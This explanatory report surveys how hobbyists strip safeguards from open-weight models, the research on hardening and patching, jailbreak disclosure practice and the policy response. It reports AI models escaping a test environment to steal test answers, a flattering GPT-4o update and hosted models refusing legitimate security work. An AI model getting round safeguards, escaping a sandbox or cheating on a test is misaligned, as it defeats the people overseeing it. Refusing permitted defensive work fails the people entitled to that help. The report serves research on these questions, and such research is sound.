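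A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, some models complied with harmful requests but had become too damaged to be much use. A hobbyist who measures only refusals would call one Qwen model a success, even though its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 after their most effective modification. Five of them were versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had hardened. One hardened version averaged 0.85 across the malicious modifications, the same as the ordinary model. Another reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the hardening had already cut its accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, so few people would use it.

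The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters, and several were different versions of the same model. But Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to modify, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model.

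Hardening was more useful against weaker attempts. When the researchers limited the amount of retraining and made only 2% of the data harmful, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, and one hardened model resisted this better than the ordinary version, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.35. Hardening might therefore help hobbyists who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even though it does little against those who remove them deliberately.

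Claims that a model's safeguards can withstand harmful fine-tuning need independent testing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams have tried to break these defences, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps.

### Repairing fine-tunes afterwards

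Han and Takahashi also tried to restore safeguards after fine-tuning. Their patch is a small add-on file computed once from the developer's official chat model. People can attach it to any fine-tune of that model without retraining. For the small models, computing the patch took a minute or two on a single chip.

The patch raised the eight Llama variants' average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8, but made them slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The side effects were worse on four variants of a much larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their safety score rose by 5.6 points, but their score for avoiding needless refusals fell by 7.6 and their general ability score fell by 2.5. The average across all four areas tested, which also included cyber misuse, fell slightly.

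These figures depend on the majority verdict of the three AI judges. When Han and Takahashi used some of the judges' individual verdicts on the same answers, the patch appeared to have made the small models less safe. So the direction of the effect is less certain than such precise figures make it seem.

Anyone running the model locally can remove the patch. It is better suited to a company that wants to offer customers a fine-tune from Hugging Face, because the company wants the safeguards and its customers can't access the weights. But Han and Takahashi tested only fixed prompts, so they don't know how well the patch would resist customers who adapted their jailbreaks to it. They also warn that someone could use the same research to weaken safeguards, and they plan to release the files in stages after a misuse review.

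### Have developers changed their releases?

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 on data derived from users' jailbreaks, which is the closest thing to a documented case of community findings changing an open-weight release. But Ai2 staff also helped make that data, and most of the users, who were chatting with AI models online, probably didn't know they were contributing. That is quite different from a developer reading about a weakness on a hobbyist forum and fixing it.

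After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested now worked less than a tenth of the time. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. OpenAI may have learned from the public jailbreaks, but it could also have found the same ones in its own logs. The improvement was fragile, since rewording the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

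| Developer and model | What the evidence documents | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Tülu 3 | Safety training on data derived from users' jailbreaks | Whether any hobbyist's report played a part |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | A safety test built from publicly shared jailbreaks | Whether a result of that test changed the release |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A study of deliberate modification before release | Whether hobbyists' uncensored models prompted it |
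| OpenAI, ChatGPT (closed) | Many public jailbreaks stopped working after an update | Whether the public jailbreaks led to the update |

Casper and colleagues read the model cards and technical reports that developers published with ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, though Alibaba, for Qwen3, and Google, for Gemma 3, wrote no more than three sentences about it. None mentioned training the model to resist modification. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happened when someone modified the model on purpose.

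This matters even more for image models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They checked the documentation for six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and found that it mentioned selecting training data for safety for only two of them.

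A developer may do more than it reports, and practice may have improved since the review, which covered models released up to October 2025. No developer reported a staged release for any of the ten model families in the review, but Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in 2026. These documents don't show whether any developer has strengthened a release because hobbyists stripped the safeguards from an earlier one. The strongest evidence would be a statement in which a developer names the finding and describes the resulting change.

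### Why older copies stay vulnerable

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model and has to train a new one. Hardening changes the weights, so it also produces a new file that people must choose to download. A patch like Han and Takahashi's can work on an old copy, but only if the copy's owner attaches the patch. Hossain and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't enforce protections while other people fine-tune the models or afterward.

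In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

A better-protected release also does little to stop someone who can use the previous one. If a developer publishes an unfiltered model this year and a filtered one next year, the filter becomes useful only when the new model, without it, could offer more dangerous help than the old one. Open models have been improving quickly, so the filter could become useful fairly soon, but only if other developers filter their models as well.

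Deciding when to publish a jailbreak is harder for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a closed model can wait until the company has fixed the problem, and then publication does much less harm. Waiting can protect the next release of an open-weight model, but older copies will be just as vulnerable when the jailbreak is published. The case for publishing anyway is that people who run those copies need to know about the weakness, especially if they offer the model to the public.

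### Problems that remain unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern the limits of filtering training data. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field, but not when the aim is to prevent toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it would work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model might also gain dangerous knowledge by combining information from documents that each look harmless.

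Most research on resistance to modification looks at fine-tuning. Merging and quantization can also weaken safeguards, but researchers haven't properly tested hardened models against people who use these methods on purpose. Hobbyists merge and quantize models every day, so they would probably discover within days whether a newly released hardened model's safeguards survived, though they might report the result only by uploading an uncensored version.

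Developers also lack a reliable way to track where a flawed model has spread. They can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but fine-tuning, merging and quantization can make current marks undetectable. Researchers can instead compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, but mapping a whole hub would take millions of them, and the existing methods don't handle merged models. A developer that discovered a serious weakness would struggle to list the affected descendants, let alone warn their users.

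A developer could also delay full release by keeping part of the model on its own servers while people run the rest at home. The developer could watch how they use it and publish the remainder later. This would slow the model down because the two parts have to exchange data constantly, and users might reconstruct the missing part. But hobbyists' findings could still change the model before everyone had a complete copy.

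It is unclear whether any defence built into the weights can be strong enough. Enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also think private companies have little incentive to develop better defences.

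## Why do hobbyists do this, and why do they seldom report what they find?

Most hobbyists probe or modify models because they enjoy it or because they want a model that does as they ask, and they can do this without telling a developer anything. Someone who wants to report a weak safeguard in an open-weight model may struggle to find anyone interested, and the report won't change the copies people already have.

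### What hobbyists say they want

Eric Hartford, the fine-tuner who asked 01.AI to rename the parts of Yi-34B, explained in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*, why he made such models. Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. People who ran these models at home therefore got OpenAI's idea of what a model shouldn't discuss. Hartford thought this was a good standard for a popular public chatbot, but he didn't want it in every model.

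He argued that ChatGPT's answers reflected American culture and had a liberal and progressive bias, and that Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own. He complained that refusals get in the way of legal uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic roleplay, or satisfying curiosity about how something dangerous works. He also thought a model on his own computer should do what he tells it to, just as his toaster does. Finally, he argued that people who want to give a model their own values need to start with one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

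The ownership argument works best for someone who keeps the model to themselves. Hartford published his models, and a stranger who downloads one may use it against other people. His answer was that users are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife or a lighter. A commenter on the post found a problem with the argument about values. Refusals are fairly easy to spot in training data, but somebody has to decide which answers are biased, so whoever removes them may just add a bias of their own. (A ruder commenter said Hartford only wanted erotic roleplay, which was on his list anyway.)

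Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, is more concerned with power. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried in May 2026, he objected that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which he said creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He considers a model a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, so he expects criminals to use it too.

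Weidmann is right that access is unequal. Anthropic, for example, lets vetted organisations use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. But removing the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't make it as capable as the best closed ones, or give anyone the hardware to run the largest open models. The comparison with a search engine is also incomplete, because a search engine can supply the same facts but doesn't praise the user's plan. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other company.

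Many people have more practical motives, such as keeping their conversations private or avoiding models that refuse harmless questions. Some object to political censorship, such as DeepSeek-R1's refusal to discuss subjects that are sensitive in China. People who work in security want a model that will discuss attacks. Few of them need a model with no safeguards. Privacy only requires a local model, and a novelist who wants help with a violent scene doesn't need help with malware. But abliteration aims to remove refusals of every kind, including those these users had no reason to remove.

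Money and status matter to some of the people who make the models. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm gave Hartford a grant to continue his work without pressure to make a profit. The firm didn't disclose the amount. Hartford also takes donations through his blog, and at least one company has commissioned an uncensored model from him. This support depends on people knowing and using his models, so he has good reason to publish them, whatever his other motives.

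### What 28 early red-teamers said

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people about why they attack language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and lasted almost an hour on average. The researchers started with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each of them to suggest others. Participants included researchers at large technology companies, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

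Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One failed to get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Drax, so they asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their feelings, and found it more entertaining than a fight. Many participants also worried about harm, especially misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on products built on a model. Some attacked models as part of their jobs, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many mentioned the attention that a good post brings, and one had reached 100,000 people with a single tweet.

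Even people who worry about harm may prefer a public post to a private report. One participant wanted to show the public that OpenAI didn't have its models under control. Posting a screenshot of the model misbehaving might have done that, but emailing OpenAI would not have.

The participants described their intentions as harmless, but the study was unlikely to find anyone who would say otherwise. Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also made the absence of malice part of their definition of red-teaming. The interviews predate r/LocalLLaMA and much of their discussion is about ChatGPT, so they are better evidence about people who write jailbreaks than about people who alter a model's weights.

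Professionals were looking for ways a model fails, while hobbyists often just wanted it to follow their instructions. Hobbyists with that goal have what they wanted once they get past a safeguard, so they have less reason than professionals to write up the failure.

Some participants kept public collections of jailbreaks, which developers used, and participants saw methods stop working from one week to the next. Someone who posts a jailbreak for a hosted model may therefore be reporting it to its developer without meaning to.

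### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of unrestricted models gained a powerful example in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the security team wanted to use AI models to analyze the log the agent had left, which contained more than 17,000 events. The team first tried hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

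The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model helped the team work out what the attacker had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant the team didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the log to a hosted model outside the company's systems.

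*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The refusals were at least partly by design. About two weeks before the attack, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by The Stack that it had set Fable's cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic accepted some needless refusals in order to catch more attacks, and Hugging Face ran into them.

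Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought that restrictions meant to make people safer might be making them less safe. He added that Claude Fable had refused even to proofread his article on the subject.

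The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate security work. It is much weaker evidence for removing safeguards from open-weight models, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, and that version was permissive enough. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Delangue went further, but his business depends on open models.

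Delangue had argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who don't respect any safeguards. A day after Forlini published his remarks, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, not a criminal with an uncensored model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off other protections to test how well they could hack. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The incident therefore shows both how safeguards can hinder a defender and what can happen when a developer turns them off.

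Few hobbyists could have copied Hugging Face's solution. One reader of the company's announcement asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for people who can't afford a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop AI computers, which is far more than most people have at home. Nobody in the discussion had tested the smaller model on a log like this one.

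#### The reply that defenders could have applied for access

Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes that offered less restricted models to vetted defenders. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. If it had enrolled earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

It might still have run into trouble. PromptArmor, which sells AI security software, points out in *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* that Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5. Security teams have also reported refusals from models whose restrictions were supposed to be relaxed. And Anthropic required that conversations with Fable 5 be recorded and that staff be allowed to review them. Many companies wouldn't accept those terms for a log that contains passwords and customer data.

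OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests a narrower exception. A company under attack would give the provider verifiable evidence that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. The provider could then relax the relevant safeguards for that job only. This would help with refusals, but the provider would have to check the evidence fast enough to be useful during an attack.

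Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run locally before anything happens. Trusted access also takes preparation, since a company has to pass the checks first. The incident is therefore a reason for defenders to prepare, and a local model has the added advantage that nobody else can withdraw it.

### Why findings go unreported

It is unclear how often hobbyists report what they find. Inie and colleagues labelled some passages in their interviews "responsible disclosure", but they deliberately didn't count how many participants said what. The belief that hobbyists seldom report harmful failures rests mainly on how few such reports appear in public. Liu and colleagues, for example, found very few in the Hugging Face threads they labelled. That count would miss private emails to developers, so the true rate could be higher.

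One likely reason hobbyists seldom report what they find is that many users of uncensored models see refusals as the flaw. In a Hugging Face thread called *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that a supposedly uncensored model had refused to explain how to make an illegal drug. The user included the model's reply and noted that one version of the underlying Mistral model had the same problem while another didn't. The model's maker answered that "uncensored" meant only that the training data contained no refusals, and that the underlying model had its own biases.

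Apart from its subject, this was a good bug report, because the user gave evidence, compared versions and told the model's maker. Hobbyists evidently can report faults when they want them fixed, but someone who finds a weak safeguard may be happy to leave it weak. This doesn't explain why they seldom report wrong medical advice or malware, which hardly any user wants.

Developers may also learn little from a report that somebody has removed a model's safeguards, because they already know it can be done. OpenAI did it to gpt-oss before releasing the model, and government testers assume that others will. That developers learn little is an inference from these testing practices, not from developers' comments on such reports. It also applies only to reports of the removal itself, since a developer might be very interested to hear that an altered model had done something dangerous that the developer's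 tests had missed.

#### Nobody to tell, and little to gain

Most of the evidence about contacts and rewards comes from professional researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor et al. (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and drew on their own and their colleagues' experience. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all paid bounties for security flaws. But companies' legal protections for testers mainly covered traditional problems, such as unauthorised account access, and generally left out jailbreaks and harmful output. The chance of getting any reply to a report varied widely between companies, and people with connections seemed to do better.

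Some of this has improved. Anthropic, for instance, has since paid outsiders for jailbreaks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave still argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If professional researchers don't know whom to contact, hobbyists probably don't either. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can at least post on its Hugging Face page, though nobody has to answer.

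A public post can bring attention within an hour, and other hobbyists may improve on the idea. Inie and colleagues describe small group chats in which people adapted one another's jailbreaks, much as actors improvise a scene. A private report brings no such rewards unless the company pays or gives credit. Longpre and colleagues found that even professional researchers sometimes shared findings only with close contacts because they were unsure what they could safely publish.

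Many hobbyists also lack the records needed for a useful report. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised system for keeping their prompts or the model's answers, although many thought they should have one. They relied on memory, screenshots and scattered notes. A developer can't do much with a screenshot if nobody remembers which version of the model produced it. There is better evidence for this barrier than for most of the others, and hobbyists could remove it themselves, since many chat programs already save conversations.

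#### Fear of bans and lawsuits

Testers of hosted models have good reason to fear losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist got no warning or explanation and lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

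A local model needs no account, so the developer has nothing to suspend. According to Longpre and colleagues, this was one reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama models. Fear of a ban therefore can't explain why people who test local models don't report flaws, unless they worry about losing access to the same company's hosted services.

Hobbyists face some legal risk. A licence can set conditions on the use of downloaded weights, and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester of Llama 2 had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues warn that asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some places, even if the purpose is to test the model. Sexual material involving children is the clearest case. For ordinary failures, such as a wrong dose or a biased answer, a developer seems to have little reason to sue someone for reporting them.

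Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is skewed. It comes from people who chose to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the legal uncertainty deterred entirely. It also leaves out most hobbyists, who may never have read a model's licence.

#### No visible result

When people report a flaw in a hosted model, they can often see whether the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually address a jailbreak once they know of it. With an open-weight model, the tester's copy won't change, and if the report improves the next release, the tester might never find out.

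This probably discourages some people, but Inie and colleagues' interviews can't confirm it because their participants mostly discussed models that companies kept updating. It also applies less to faults in settings files. Unsloth's reports about Gemma and Phi-4 led to corrections that anyone could download, so its developers could see that reporting worked.

### Proposals to make reporting easier

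Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. The first, a "legal safe harbor", is a promise not to sue testers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The rules would typically require them to report a flaw promptly, protect other people's data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith. The second, a "technical safe harbor", is a promise to try not to suspend good-faith testers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve testers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

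Longpre and colleagues say the protection would depend on what a person had done, so people with bad intentions couldn't secure it just by claiming to be researchers. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. The promises also wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but the word "academic" leaves hobbyists unsure whether their own safety research is covered. Approval by a university would also suit a doctoral student better than someone who tests models at home under a pseudonym.

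In 2025, Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed broader changes to how AI flaws are reported. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" and said that some jailbreakers simply post their methods on social media. MIT News lists three main recommendations: a standard form for reporting flaws, support from large AI companies for outsiders who report them, and a way to share reports between companies. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes guidelines for acting in good faith that would accompany the form.

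A standard form could help hobbyists a good deal by reminding them to record the details that a screenshot leaves out. For a local model, those details need to include the exact file, the quantization, the program and its settings. Sharing reports matters too, since models from several developers may have the same flaw and a hobbyist is unlikely to write to every developer.

Companies have begun to adopt some of these ideas. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that join promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen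 said the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

HackerOne limits the protection to AI systems that the participating company owns or controls. A developer controls its own chatbot, but not a copy of its open-weight model on somebody's laptop, let alone a stranger's fine-tune of that model. People who test local models may therefore get little from this protection, though they also need it less.

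OpenAI and Anthropic still keep fairly tight control of outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications and assigns their work, which for some amounts to only five to ten hours a year. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws but asks them to give notice and coordinate the timing. This is reasonable for a hosted service, where a delay gives the company time to fix the flaw.

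The most promising development for hobbyists is FLARE-AI, a site where anyone, not only researchers, can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched it in July 2026 and describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs to see it, but at launch it was still a demonstration, and reports went only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

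A hobbyist might find that a compressed fine-tune of one of Alibaba's models gives dangerous medical advice. The fault could lie in Alibaba's original model, the fine-tuner's training data or the compression. If a report reached Alibaba, the fine-tuner and the repackager, the hobbyist wouldn't have to work out who was responsible. But all three would have to join the reporting system first, and many fine-tuners and repackagers are individuals who do this work in their spare time.

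## How have hosting platforms and governments responded?

Hugging Face usually removes malware soon after someone reports it, but it leaves most uncensored models up, including some whose pages advertise them for cyberattacks. Governments have done little about the people who make these models. The main EU and US rules apply to large developers or to illegal content, and almost no hobbyists who alter language models would fall under them.

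### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to computer systems, as well as content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks changes to the company's terms, reproduces this wording and notes that clear violations are subject to immediate action.

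What the ban covers depends largely on the word "designed". Any model that writes good code can write some malicious code, so the ban can't sensibly cover every model with that ability. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean somebody designed it for attacks. The same abliterated model probably complies with the policy if its page mentions only storytelling, but probably violates it if the page offers help with break-ins.

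Hugging Face can also moderate machine-learning content case by case, even if the content doesn't clearly fall into a banned category. According to ConductAtlas, the policy doesn't specify criteria, a process or any duty to give notice. This discretion lets the company react to new risks, but uploaders can't tell in advance what it will accept, and outsiders can't check whether it treats similar models alike.

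GitHub's rules on security tools are more explicit. It allows "dual-use" content, which can serve both attack and defence, because publishing it helps security researchers. It may restrict such content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack. For AI tools that could produce content such as non-consensual sexual images, GitHub considers how a project is configured, documented and marketed. These rules leave room for judgement, but they give a hobbyist who publishes a security tool a much better idea of what is allowed.

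### One removal in October 2026

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker reported this on 11 November, the same uploader still had another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of a Kimi model on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the remaining GLM-5.3 version.

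Other accounts still offered models explicitly for offensive security, including the altered GLM-5.3, which was advertised as successfully tested in producing ransomware. Marketing alone therefore doesn't explain why Hugging Face removed one such model and not the others, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about it. Perhaps somebody complained about only one page, or the company had not yet reviewed the rest.

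A rule based on marketing would be easy to evade, since an uploader can rename a model without changing its weights. It would still help, because fewer people looking for an attack tool would find one by searching. But uploaders would also learn to describe their models less honestly, which would make the models harder for researchers to find and count.

Malware gets a much firmer response. Within days, Hugging Face blocked the five models that contained hidden malicious commands, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026). It was even faster to disable the 13 repositories that JFrog traced to an AI agent. But ThreatRoundup reports that the account returned under a new name within five hours, with a fake model that triggered no warning.

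Malware is easier to act on, partly because nobody argues for keeping it and software can detect some of it automatically. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, the company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. These scans check whether a file could attack the computer that opens it, but they don't show how a model will respond to a request for ransomware.

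### Deepfake models

Hugging Face's handling of image models suggests that vague rules are only part of the problem. A language model without safeguards has many possible uses, but a model trained to make pornographic images of one named actress without her consent has an obvious purpose.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that were explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Many had file names that stated this purpose. It also found a video model of a celebrity, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. It concluded that all of this material violated Hugging Face's content policy. In June 2026, Transformer reported that the site hosted "nudification" tools for producing fake nude images of senior US political figures.

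A month later, Moon (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* that researchers had found that most of the site's models would generate non-consensual deepfakes. "Most" presumably refers to the image models the researchers examined, not to all three million models on Hugging Face, many of which don't produce images. Some of the examined models may be general-purpose ones that can make deepfakes but were built for something else, so the finding isn't evidence that most uploaders intended their models for deepfakes.

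Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared. Its users, who were already organising an archive on Discord, downloaded thousands of the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face.

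### What Nvidia's purchase could change

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face still made the October and November decisions itself.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and support open-weight models "from every model builder" (Huang, 2026). He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. He didn't mention uncensored models, and it is unclear whether "every model builder" includes the people who make them.

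Nvidia sells graphics cards to people who run models at home, and a large takedown would annoy some of them. But Nvidia is a far bigger target for regulators and for press coverage of deepfakes, so it may find the current approach embarrassing.

The US Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face, apparently because of competition concerns. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says officials want to know whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that the questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and that such investigations often take years. The investigation may delay or change the sale, but none of the reported questions concern safeguards.

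### The demonstration in Congress

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models hosted by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market", according to Michigan Public. He said people could use it to manipulate others, destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction.

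Anyone can download thousands of these models free from Hugging Face, one of the best-known sites in AI. Ogles was right that they are easy to get, but they aren't on a black market. This matters for policy because a legislature can regulate a company far more easily than it can regulate criminals.

A demonstration is unlikely to provide enough evidence for his claim about weapons, since a model that agrees to help may still give instructions that don't work. It was better suited to showing how little effort it takes to get a model that never refuses.

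### Laws, promises and proposals

| Measure | Status | What it means for modified models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Most people who modify a model have no duties as its provider |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Hosts must let people report illegal content, and must give uploaders reasons for removals |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | Covers intimate images published without consent, not the models that make them |
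| US framework for safety checks, August 2026 | Voluntary | Leaves out open-source models |
| White House document, September 2026 | A promise by companies | Doesn't bind hobbyists |
| US restrictions on open-weight models | Under discussion in July 2026 | Could affect original models as well as modified ones |

The EU comes closest to a rule for people who modify models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open. Other open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026.

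Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said this would generally happen if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A fine-tune on 300 million tokens, which is a lot for a hobbyist, would need to be about 17,000 times larger. Abliteration uses even less computing power because it edits the weights without retraining the model.

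A person can therefore remove every safeguard from a powerful model without becoming its provider under the guidelines. The threshold spares thousands of harmless fine-tuners a lot of paperwork, but it is based on how large a change is rather than how dangerous. Other laws still apply to anyone who uses a modified model to commit a crime.

The Digital Services Act could make removals easier to understand. If the uploader of the deleted GLM-5.3 version lives in the EU, Hugging Face should have told them why it removed the model. Online platforms, except small firms, must also send these explanations, without personal data, to the European Commission for a public database.

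The US had no comparable rule four months after the demonstration. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from early September, says no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but it applied to major developers and excluded open-source models.

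According to the same report, this had recently allowed a start-up called Abliteration to launch an altered version of GLM-5.3 for offensive cyber work, red-teaming and testing agents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight. The start-up kept some limits of its own, and said its models wouldn't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

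At the end of September, the heads of several AI companies signed a document at the White House agreeing that the industry should "self-police". President Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that competition between American AI companies drives the alarm over open-weight models at least as much as safety does. Companies that sell closed models gain if customers distrust open ones, but that doesn't reduce the risks.

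Restricting open-weight models in general would be a much broader step than a rule about modified ones. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reported in July that the US was considering a ban. Just before that, Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A ban on Chinese or open-weight models might have prevented this, but a rule against uncensored versions wouldn't have, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's official release.

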